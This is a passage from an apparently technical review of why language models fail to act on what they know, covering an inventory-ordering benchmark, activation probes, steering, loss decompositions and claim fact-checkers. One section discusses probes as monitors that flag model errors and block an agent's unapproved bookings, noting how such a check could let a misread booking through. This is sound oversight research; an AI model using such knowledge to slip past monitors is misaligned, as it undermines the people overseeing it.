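A small gap doesn't show that a model is safe, either. Zhang and colleagues attribute Gemini's small gap to its readiness to commit to an action, often the wrong one. It acted unsafely or prematurely on 20.9% of the guideline items, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the seven more cautious models. The gap also accounts for a minority of the errors, since even the best model got only 37.2% of the guideline items right.

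Failures to carry out correct reasoning appear more prominent in a different kind of task, operating phone apps. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) sorted cases into four groups by whether the reasoning and the execution were each correct. Execution gaps, where the model reasoned correctly but acted wrongly, dominated even in strong models. Larger models had fewer mismatches between reasoning and execution, but execution gaps remained.

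### Comparing the action with the best one available

Unlike a button game, most work has no formula for the right move, and the facts that matter are often uncertain. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) introduces a task with this kind of uncertainty in which a computer can still work out a good action from the evidence the agent has.

The agent orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Sea freight normally costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks or more. Air freight costs $15 per unit and arrives the following week, but only 20 units a week can go by air. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Six hidden conditions affect the business: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each week the agent sees a dashboard of imperfect signs of these conditions, such as waiting times at the port. It must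 write a rationale to place an order, so every run produces 26 statements of what the agent believed.

Comparing the agent with a policy that has access to the hidden conditions would overstate the agent's failure to act on what it knew. In its first week, a short customs hold looks the same on the dashboard as congestion that may last two months. A policy with access to the actual cause could order accordingly, while the agent could make the best possible use of the dashboard and still do worse. Suppose the policy with full access spends $6,000, the best policy that relies on the dashboard spends $7,000, and the agent spends $8,500. Of the agent's $2,500 in extra spending, $1,000 is due to information it never had.

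Deb and Krishnan's reference policy therefore reads the same dashboard as the agent. It keeps a probability for every possible state of each hidden condition and updates them weekly. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest action from a short menu. At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that orders up to a fixed stock level and ignores the warning signs. The skill score places the agent between the two:

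skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy)

In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Sonnet saved $562 and the reference policy saved $2,169, so Sonnet's skill score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means the agent would have saved money by ignoring the signs and following the simple rule.

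Deb and Krishnan disclose that the reference policy still has one advantage over the agent. It has access to the true probabilities that drive the simulation, such as the 85% chance that established port congestion lasts another week, up to a limit. The agent has only a description in words, so some of its shortfall may still come from missing information.

Even without that advantage, the skill score couldn't separate the two kinds of failure, because an agent can also lose money by misreading the dashboard. That is why the rationales matter. Deb and Krishnan had another model, GPT-5-mini, read each one and list the conditions that the agent described as a current problem. They tested four models on fifty seeds, each of which fixes all the hidden events in advance, so every model faced the same 283 episodes of trouble. The stockout columns show how often the agent ran short in weeks when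 something was really wrong:

| Model | Episodes named | Skill score | Stockouts in correctly diagnosed weeks | Stockouts in undiagnosed weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four models identified most of the problems, usually in the week they began, but two of them did worse than the simple rule. In the 15 seeds where port congestion lasted for weeks and overlapped with rising demand, every model ran short in 34% to 43% of the weeks it had diagnosed correctly.

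The 34% to 43% is not the rate at which models ignored what they knew. Every model ran short more often in the weeks it diagnosed than in those it missed because, as Deb and Krishnan explain, trouble bad enough to notice is also bad enough to cause a shortage. A shortage may also result from an order that the agent should have placed weeks earlier, before there was anything to diagnose. A better measure would subtract the shortages that the reference policy had in the same weeks.

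Counting shortages also doesn't measure the opposite failure, spending too much to prevent them. When the canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro diagnosed the closure correctly. It then locked in freight prices for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 more units, although demand was about 20 a week and 117 units were already on the way. It finished that run with a skill of −1.45. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the seeds with a spike in freight prices, it never used the free option to lock in a rate, even though it named the spikes in its rationales.

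Claude Sonnet 5's worst weeks are harder to classify. In one run it recognised the port congestion in week 16. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were in transit. Those units were stuck behind the same congestion. Deb and Krishnan treat this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis. But the model had not concluded that the congestion would delay its stock, so it didn't fully know about the congestion under the stricter definition of knowledge, which requires a model to believe what follows from a fact.

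The detection figures also have a weakness. They measure recall but not the false-positive rate, because none of the scores count problems that an agent names in calm weeks. This matters most for the two models with negative scores, which may have spent some of their money on problems that didn't exist. Deb and Krishnan checked for this in the nine seeds where Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the simple rule, and found that about nine in ten of its air shipments coincided with a real disruption. For the two models with negative scores, they based their account of overspending on reading individual runs.

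The results are good evidence that the ability to name a problem doesn't explain the differences in cost between these models. They are weaker evidence that the remaining loss comes entirely from a failure to act, since a model can name a problem without knowing how severe it is or how long it will last.

### Whether the fact was available at the moment of action

A sceptic could object that a correct answer in a separate session shows only that the model can produce the fact when asked. The tester's question, "has the customer agreed?", directs the model to the relevant lines of the conversation, but nothing does so when the agent is about to book. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about tools. A model asked about its own limits has been told to assess them, whereas any assessment it makes when asked to solve a problem has to be unprompted.

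The drug-letter results support the sceptic, since GPT-4o refused more of the illogical requests when prompted to recall how the two drug names relate.

Okcu and colleagues came across the same difficulty in a simpler setting, a maze drawn in text. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose to move that way. They obtained those reports by querying the model separately, and excluded such reports from their calculation of the gap. The examples show that the model could work out from the maze that the way was blocked, but not that it had done so when it chose its move.

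Reasoning written just before the action is less open to this objection. In STOCKTAKE, the diagnosis is part of the same tool call as the order, so the model had produced the relevant fact by the time it acted. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports a similar result for games. Even when the model had stated its belief, it earned less than it would have by choosing the best response to that belief.

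But a fact that first appears late in the reasoning may come after the model has in effect made its choice. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the model also explicitly committed to a move in its reasoning, and in nearly all of them its preference had settled earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens. Investigators should therefore record where a fact appears in the reasoning as well as whether it appears.

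*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) also supports the objection. It examined actions that were possible but forbidden by a policy, and found that the internal variables that strongly influenced a model's explicit safety judgement had much less influence on which action it preferred. Asking a model for its verdict therefore only partly tests what determines its behaviour. The model still knows the fact in the ordinary sense, since it can supply it without any outside source, but a correct answer is poor evidence about which remedy will work.

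A replay of the decision gives better evidence. The investigator restores the conversation to the point just before the booking call and adds one line stating that the customer has not agreed to the purchase. If the agent now asks for her agreement, the original decision lacked that fact, and a reminder may be enough. If the agent books the seat anyway, the airline needs a way to stop or change the action. The investigator should run the replay several times. The investigator should also run it with an irrelevant line in place of the fact, because any interruption might make the agent hesitate.

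## Reading the knowledge inside the model, and trying to repair the action from there

Engineers who run a model on their own machines can look for a fact in its activations when it makes the booking call, without asking the model anything. If they find the fact, they may be able to change the activations so that the model acts on it, which would make an external check unnecessary. So far, researchers have had much more success reading activations than changing them to repair actions.

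### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. To train a probe for "the customer has agreed", the airline's engineers would label several hundred conversations yes or no, run them through the model and record the numbers at one layer. They would then fit a weight to each number, so that the weighted sum is high for conversations labelled yes and low for the others:

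p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers, w the list of weights and b a constant, while σ converts the sum into a probability. The model itself doesn't change. Because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise a few hundred examples, the engineers have to test it on conversations left out of its training.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one:

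AUROC = (pairs in which the positive case scores higher) / (all pairs of a positive and a negative case)

Guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe for medical hazards scores two dangerous cases at 0.90 and 0.45, and four harmless ones at 0.60, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10. Pairing each dangerous case with each harmless one gives eight pairs, and the dangerous case scores higher in six of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Flagging cases that score above 0.55 catches one dangerous case and wrongly flags one harmless one, while lowering the threshold to 0.40 catches both dangerous cases but wrongly flags two harmless ones. The AUROC is 0.75 at either threshold because it measures only how the probe ranks the cases.

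### Hazards the model missed and a probe detected

Basu and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 short texts about patients and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard that required action. A physician wrote half of the texts. The other half were real messages, with identifying details removed, from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged that 144 of the 400 contained a hazard. The model answered in its own words, and a program searched the answers for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor". By that count, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%.

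Basu and colleagues also trained a probe at each of the model's 28 layers to predict the physicians' verdict. The best one reached an AUROC of 0.982. They subtract 45.1% from 98.2% and call the result a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

That subtraction mixes two different measures. The 45.1% is recall (sensitivity), while the 98.2% describes a ranking. The probe's accuracy allows a fairer comparison. It classified 96.25% of the 400 cases correctly, so it made about 15 errors. Even if every error was a missed hazard, it caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 89.6%. The gap in recall is at least 44 points on the original count of the model's answers.

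The original count was also too strict. The model often advised the reader to contact "the patient's healthcare provider", but the program searched for phrases like "contact your provider". When Basu and colleagues refined the program, the model's measured recall rose to 72.9%, or 105 of the 144 hazards. That is about 17 points below the probe's worst case of 89.6%.

Some of the remaining gap may come from how the physicians defined a clinical hazard, rather than from knowledge that the model failed to use. The probe learned from the physicians' labels, while the model had to infer what they would count as a hazard. For example, they counted 21 cases about privacy. A model that classified privacy as an administrative matter would miss these cases, but a probe could learn from the labels to include them.

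Hazards were also concentrated in the physician-written half of the dataset, which contained 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases. A classifier that could only tell which half a text came from would score an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already reached 0.96 at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, so much of the signal may come from the wording of the texts. Separate scores for the two halves would help show how much of the 0.982 reflects medical judgement.

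Even so, the model recommended no urgent action for 39 hazards under the refined count. Some of these are probably real knowledge-action gaps, but the study doesn't provide a way to tell how many.

### Steering the model towards the right action

Steering changes the activations while the model is producing its answer:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction (a fixed list of numbers), and α is how strongly researchers add it. If some direction separates the hazards a model reports from those it misses, adding it might make the model report hazards it would otherwise miss.

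Basu and colleagues tried four methods. The first used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, and raised the 20 features most strongly associated with hazards to fixed values. The other two methods, activation patching and the "truthfulness separator vector", both added the average difference in activations between detected and missed hazards, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

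| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching at strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, separator vector at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
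| Qwen, random direction at strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The separator vector did best, correcting 24% of the missed hazards and disrupting 6% of the correct detections. With Steerling-8B, random concepts worked about as well as hazard concepts, and the most effective setting turned the hazard concepts off. The Steerling-8B corrections therefore seem to come from disturbing the model in general.

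Basu and colleagues suggest that the sparse autoencoder results were zero because later layers compensated for the change. That may be right, but replacing a layer's activations with an imperfect reconstruction would normally change at least a few answers, so an exact zero could also mean that the edit never took effect.

Even the 24% is open to doubt. At strength 1, the separator vector corrected five cases and lost five, while a random direction corrected seven and lost seven. At strength 5 it clearly beat a random direction, but the researchers ran out of computing time before making the same comparison at strength 10. They also appear to have derived the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on. The counts cover only hazards, so a vector that made the model recommend urgent care for everyone would look like a success. Under the refined program, about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards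 had not been missed, so some of the corrections may only be changes of wording.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, avoided the problem of wording by using multiple-choice medical questions. The study focused on questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but got wrong in the others. A probe distinguished these failures from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common type. Liu then tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved the model's accuracy.

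Steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined in detail, but the changes did more harm than good. The same code could also steer the model's tendency to refuse requests, so the code was working.

Liu's explanation is that the direction for these failures overlapped by 88% with a general difference between right and wrong answers. Pushing along the shared part reduced accuracy by 12.1 points, presumably because the model uses it to reason. The direction for refusal had almost no such overlap. The explanation is plausible, but two directions are too few to establish a rule. A small trained network that adjusted the activations more flexibly gained 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong.

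*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure in a different kind of model. In small tests, seven ways of choosing a direction, including using the probe's own weights, all changed the outputs, but not as intended.

Steering has worked better for the decision to call a tool. In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied requests that a model could answer properly only with a tool such as a search engine. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe separated requests that needed a tool from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.9996, yet the model made no call in over 80% of the cases where it should have. ASA reads the probe once, before the model starts writing. If the probe's output clearly indicates that the request needs a tool, ASA adds a direction that makes a call more likely. If it clearly indicates that the request doesn't, ASA subtracts the direction.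 Otherwise, ASA does nothing.

The method reduced the rate of unnecessary calls from 15% to 5% and raised the model's F1 score from 0.18 to 0.50. F1 combines the share of needed calls that the model makes with the share of its calls that are needed, and a perfect score is 1. The improvement is large, but the score is still far below what a nearly perfect probe would allow. A developer who trusted the probe could have ordinary software require the call and leave the model to fill in the details.

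This may have succeeded because calling a tool is close to a yes-or-no decision. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found a direction inside the model for this decision that carried over between tools, subjects and ways of phrasing a request. It also found that the surrounding instructions incline the model towards a call, and that the content of the request can suppress that inclination. Judging whether a patient is in danger takes more steps, and may not be controlled by a single direction.

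### Measuring what the agent lost by ignoring its own beliefs

Okcu and colleagues used probes for a more precise purpose, to calculate the split Δ = R + I for individual decisions. The two parts are:

R = (expected value of the best action under the agent's beliefs) − (expected value of the action taken)

I = (expected value if the agent could learn the state before choosing) − (expected value of the best action under its beliefs)

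Suppose an agent thinks that the world is in state A with probability 0.6 and state B with probability 0.4. It can go left or right:

| | State A (0.6) | State B (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Right | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

If the agent goes right, R = 6.0 − 4.4 = 1.6. An agent that could learn the state first would go left in A and right in B, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. So I = 9.2 − 6.0 = 3.2, and the total expected loss is 4.8.

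Supplying a fact can remove I but need not remove R, an inference that goes beyond Okcu and colleagues' own claims. If someone tells the agent which state it is in, I is zero because the agent has nothing left to learn. If the agent then picks the better action each time, R is zero too. But if it still goes right in both states, it loses 8 in state A and nothing in state B. The average loss is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, the same as before, and all of it now counts as R.

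To measure R and I, Okcu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, play 200 games in their text maze. The model had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it could see the whole map at every step. The researchers used probes to estimate what the model's activations contained about its position, the key and the door. They used these estimates and the values they inferred from its moves to calculate the loss for 3,194 decisions. For each decision, they calculated the loss once for the move the model chose when forced to answer immediately and once for the move it made after reasoning.

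| Average per decision | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R, loss from not following its beliefs | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| I, value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Δ, total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

R made up 69% of the loss before reasoning and 46% after. So reasoning seems to have helped the model act on the information it had, even though its activations represented the maze less precisely by the end. Okcu and colleagues found the same pattern on states the probes had not seen in training, though the total loss there barely fell.

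The rise in I does not show that the agent forgot where it was, because the map remained in the context throughout and the agent could still find its position there. The probe identified the exact position in 34.8% of unfamiliar states before reasoning and 13.1% after it, but the probes read only the last three tokens before the move. By then, those tokens may have carried more information about the chosen direction than about the position. When Okcu and colleagues asked the model directly about walls in 15 states, it answered correctly every time. The probe that used activations from before the reasoning correctly identified whether the left side was blocked in only 73.3% of those states. A probe that reads less than the model can access will tend to classify unused information as missing.

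R also depends on the inferred values. If they are wrong, a move that served the agent's purpose can count as a failure to act on its beliefs. Before reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves in unfamiliar states, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. After reasoning, they predicted 45.2%, so some of the fall in R may come from a better estimate of the agent's values.

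Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the agent's choice. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing all the activations for up to 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. The agent was choosing among four moves, so even simple decisions can be hard to steer.

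Changing the text of the reasoning was far more effective. The researchers added a sentence claiming that the agent's second choice was correct. The agent switched every time when it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

This suggests that a reminder in words could do more than editing the activations. But the added sentence identified a move as correct, which is more an instruction than a fact. An agent might follow "go left" and still ignore "there is a wall on the right".

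### Playing against an opponent the model could predict

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tested what happens when the added text contains a belief instead of an order. In its simplest game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and a table in the prompt lists the points for each combination. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from earlier rounds. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b to give their next move as a single letter.

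A probe trained on the model's activations usually estimated hidden facts more accurately than the model did when asked. The researchers then worked out which move would be best if the probe's estimate of the opponent were right. That move would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

The 95% is less striking than it seems because the researchers scored the model on the probabilities it gave to both letters, so even a small probability on the worse letter would count as a loss. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B gained only 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, and following the probe's estimate would have supplied 96.2% of the rest.

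Not all of this loss comes from ignoring beliefs about the opponent. The researchers drew the points in the table at random between 0 and 10. If they drew each number independently, then in about half of the games one letter scores more whatever the opponent does, and the model can find the better move from the table alone. A bias towards the letter A also explains part of the loss. When A was the better move, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they were much less decisive when B was better.

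Steering towards a belief about the opponent had a modest effect. It moved the model's play in the intended direction in about 70% of trials of this game, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' play much more and reduced the bias towards A. But the models did not consistently earn more points, in this game or in the two more complicated games the researchers tried.

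That is the most direct evidence that supplying information may leave R in place. The models received an accurate estimate of the opponent in plain words and still didn't reliably choose the move that followed from it. However, they had to answer with a single letter, which gave them no room to calculate, and reasoning helped in the maze. Newer models may also do better. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed when there were two possible moves but reopened with three.

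### Whether the model was using what the probe found

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, gives one reason a model may not use what a probe finds. The model's activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. To find out whether the model depends on a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see what happens.

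*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) probed and replaced activations in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that contained the objects, but replacing those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

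Language models show a similar mismatch. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into features of the model and found that those most closely aligned with the probe weren't necessarily the ones that affected the model's behaviour. This may be why adding a probe's weights to the activations so often fails as a repair.

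Information can also remain in the model until the last step without being used. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that always chooses its first option, even though its score for the second option reveals the right answer exactly. Such a model answers wrongly whenever the first option is wrong, despite having lost no information. The paper adds that even a real loss of information between the activations and the scores would not prove that the loss caused a wrong action.

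*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* partly answers the objection. Every component that reads a model's activations first computes weighted sums of them, as a simple probe does. So if the probe can extract a fact, the next component could have extracted it too, which is enough to distinguish the failure from ignorance.

The reply assumes that the model worked out the fact and the probe only read it. To test this, the researchers trained a predictor as simple as the probe on the raw information in the prompt. It did little better than chance at identifying the type of opponent, so there the probe was reading something the model had worked out. But the predictor did nearly as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent played A, which mostly requires counting earlier moves. The comparison of points in the 95% of games relies on that estimate, so it shows that the model failed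 to use information in its context, but it is weaker evidence that the model had already drawn the right conclusion. For the same reason, it would be useful to compare the triage probe with a predictor trained only on the words of the 400 patient texts.

### Using the probe as a monitor

If a probe can detect a hazard that the model fails to report, acting on the probe's output may be better than steering the model. Basu and colleagues propose using probes as independent monitors that flag likely errors for human review. This requires only that the probe be accurate, whether or not the model was using the same information.

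The rarer the errors, the more false alarms reviewers must check for each error they find. About 6% of the real Medicaid messages contained a hazard. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 such messages, 60 of them hazardous, and uses a probe with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate (invented figures). If the model misses 16 of the 60 hazards and the probe has the same recall on those, the probe will flag about 14 of them, along with 47 harmless messages. Reviewers would find one missed hazard for roughly every four flags, which a clinic might accept but an airline might find tiresome.

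Real probes may be less accurate. Liu tested one to decide when the model should withhold its answer. The probe had an AUROC of 0.716 on cases it wasn't trained on, but only 0.610 on the main test, which had a different mix of right and wrong answers and less randomness in the model's word choice. When the model answered only the 60% of questions that the probe rated most reliable, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. By these figures, about 59% of the withheld answers were correct.

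Methods that were simpler or used less computation did as well as the probe. Asking the model how confident it was gave an AUROC of 0.635, although asking also made its answers less accurate. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts gave 72.7% accuracy without withholding any answers, but it took ten times as much computation. For questions like these, a probe is mainly attractive when a developer has only enough computing power for one attempt.

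This kind of monitor also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models such as GPT-5 don't generally give customers. The airline could therefore use one only if it ran an open model or if the seller provided the monitor.

With that access, the airline could attach a probe for "the customer has agreed" to the booking tool and block any purchase for which the probe's score is too low. This could work even if the agent ignored the confirmation rule, because the software would enforce the rule and use the probe only to check whether the customer had agreed. But the probe depends on the agent's own interpretation of the conversation. If the agent took "looking for the cheapest seat" as consent, the probe's score might be high enough to let the booking through.

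## Checking statements against retrieved sources

Unlike a probe, a check against the airline's fare rules needs only the text of the answer and doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation.

Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket asks the airline's assistant about changes and luggage. The assistant replies: "You can't change a basic economy ticket, but the airline will refund it in full within 24 hours of booking. An extra bag costs $50, which is a bargain for a family holiday." (The reply and the fare rules below are invented.) Fact-checking software splits the reply into claims, searches for evidence on each, judges whether the evidence supports it, and revises or withholds the reply if necessary.

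### FActScore and SAFE

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for checking long answers that later work followed. They had three commercial systems write biographies of 183 people. Freelancers then broke each biography into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. The FActScore is the share of atomic facts that Wikipedia supports. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

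Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version. Its best estimates came within two points of the human scores, but these scores are averages, so facts wrongly accepted and facts wrongly rejected cancel out. Labelling every fact at random would have come within 8.3 points of ChatGPT's score. A checker can therefore rank models well and still be unreliable at identifying which sentence in a particular answer is wrong.

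In 2024 Wei and colleagues released SAFE, which searches Google instead of Wikipedia and covers subjects other than biography. It also gives credit for the number of supported facts, because FActScore gives a perfect score to a model that writes a single true sentence.

### From an answer to a list of claims

The assistant's reply contains four statements: the ban on changes, the refund, the bag fee and the remark about a bargain. A checker could split them further, but *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) shows that this splitting has no natural stopping point. A sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split into one claim per state, and eventually into claims as basic as "California exists".

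Tiny claims also distort the score. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE split one description of a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." When a claim is too large, one verdict has to cover both true and false parts. In Min and colleagues' data, 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, try to avoid both problems by checking each sentence as a whole unless its structure is complex. Their software draws a graph of the entities in the sentence and links those that the sentence says are connected. It checks the connections separately if the graph has disconnected parts or if two entities are more than three links apart.

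Splitting causes few problems in at least one specialist field. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, reports faulty splits in 11 of 120 manually reviewed passages. Most were minor, and correcting them barely changed the scores.

Each claim then has to make sense on its own. "The airline will refund it" becomes "the airline refunds a basic economy ticket in full within 24 hours of booking". But "an extra bag costs $50" already looks complete. Suppose the airline charges $50 with a standard ticket and $65 with a basic economy one. The claim would pass the check, although the customer, who has a basic economy ticket, would pay $65.

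Metropolitansky and Larson propose testing whether a claim is missing important context by writing a second version with as much context as possible, searching for evidence on both versions, and comparing the verdicts. Missing context is harmful if it changes the verdict. It can also produce the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, the claim "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence about Stephen Miller and immigration policy, could be judged true because of a page about a different Miller who designs buildings.

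The remark about a bargain is an opinion, so there is nothing to look up, but FActScore and SAFE would still extract it as a claim to check. Song and colleagues' checker, VeriScore, keeps only claims about events or states that a reliable source could confirm. VeriScore extracted 2.31 such claims per sentence from GPT-4's continuations of recent non-fiction books, compared with 0.03 from short stories.

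Filtering can discard false claims before anyone checks them. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's relevance filter discarded claims that a search could have verified. Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, drops a whole sentence if any part of it is too ambiguous to resolve. A checker should therefore show which sentences it skipped, or readers may assume those sentences passed.

### Searching for evidence

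The airline can look for evidence on the three remaining claims on the open web or in its own collection of fare rules. The collection is the better choice for claims about the airline's own policies, since a travel blog may still list last year's fees.

General knowledge is harder to confine to a fixed collection of sources. FActScore checks a biography against a single Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly named the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marked the director's name as unsupported because it was on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. The paper's method, BAFE, also starts with a Wikipedia page, but then runs one Google search for each fact the page doesn't support.

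*FactAlign* (2024) tested how much the choice of source matters by replacing Google with Wikipedia in SAFE. It reports that the number of supported facts had a correlation of 0.93 with the original, but the number of unsupported facts, which a checker is meant to find, had a correlation of only 0.82.

Retrieving more text doesn't reliably help. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini caught 16.1% of unsupported sentences when it had ten search results for each, but only 10.9% when it had twenty. Adding a second search, aimed at the parts the first had left unresolved, raised the figure from 16.1% to 52.0%. Overall accuracy rose only from 79.3% to 81.7%, because most of the sentences were supported and the model had already accepted nearly all of those with one search.

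### Judging whether the evidence supports the claim

The judge is usually a language model, and it needs the retrieved text to judge accurately. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check InstructGPT's claims from memory, it estimated a FActScore of 82.1%, nearly double the 42.5% from human annotators. With Wikipedia passages, its estimate fell to 47.6%, so most of the error had come from missing information.

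For the assistant's reply, the results might look like this:

| Claim as searched | Relevant fare rule | Verdict | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger can't change a basic economy ticket | No changes to basic economy tickets | Supported | Keep it |
| The airline refunds a basic economy ticket in full within 24 hours of booking | None found | Unsupported | Search again or remove it |
| An extra bag costs $50 with a basic economy ticket | $65 with basic economy, $50 with a standard ticket | Contradicted | Change to $65 |

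Many checkers would label both of the last two claims "unsupported". Song and colleagues had three people examine the search results for 320 claims. The results supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted nine, and were inconclusive for the other 135. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims in one category.

That may be acceptable for comparing models, but it's a poor basis for correcting an answer. The refund rule may well exist somewhere the search didn't reach. Marking that claim "undecided" would be more accurate, and would stop the airline from telling customers they can't have a refund.

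The judge can be a small model trained for this task or a large general one. LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, allows a direct comparison because it pairs each claim with the document to check it against, so the judge doesn't have to search. It uses this score:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims passed + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

The second share is the checker's recall, and the first is one minus its false-positive rate. Passing every claim therefore scores 50%.

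Small models do well on this benchmark. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% for a model with one billion weights, compared with 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B, an earlier trained judge seven times the size, and 75.9% for GPT-4o. Including written reasoning in the training examples seems to have been essential, since the same model scored only 57.5% when trained on verdicts alone. The version trained with reasoning scored 64.7% on a separate set of scientific claims, so an airline would need to test such a judge on its own documents before relying on it.

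In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested an unnamed general model newer than GPT-4o on a sample of 2,992 claims from the benchmark. The model scored 79.6%, close to the 79.5% that the best trained model on the public leaderboard scored on the full set.

Judges with similar scores can make different errors. The general model passed 79.7% of supported claims and caught 79.5% of unsupported ones. Two cheaper commercial judges passed about 89% but caught only about 67%. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) also found that a cheap judge and a frontier model tied on accuracy but made different mistakes. The airline's choice of judge depends on whether it would rather miss errors or flag correct statements.

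### Combining the verdicts and revising the answer

One of the reply's three claims is supported, so its FActScore would be 33%. That number isn't much use to the customer, because it gives the refund and the bag fee equal weight and doesn't show which statement to distrust. Wang and colleagues use a stricter rule for complex sentences, counting the whole sentence as refuted if any part is. *FactReasoner* (2025) instead calculates probabilities from the logical relationships between the claims and the evidence, so evidence about one claim can affect the verdict on another.

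The airline needs the separate verdicts to revise the reply. If a second search finds no refund rule, the revised reply could read, "You can't change a basic economy ticket, and an extra bag costs $65." If the refund matters to the customer's decision, the airline could instead withhold the refund statement and pass the question to its staff.

If ordinary software inserts the right fee, the customer gets a correct answer whether the assistant didn't have the fee or had it but didn't use it. But the assistant may fail to use the fee again if it rewrites the answer itself.

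### Accuracy and cost of newer checkers

Zhao and colleagues compared three checkers with the majority verdict of three people on 786 facts from biographies:

| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
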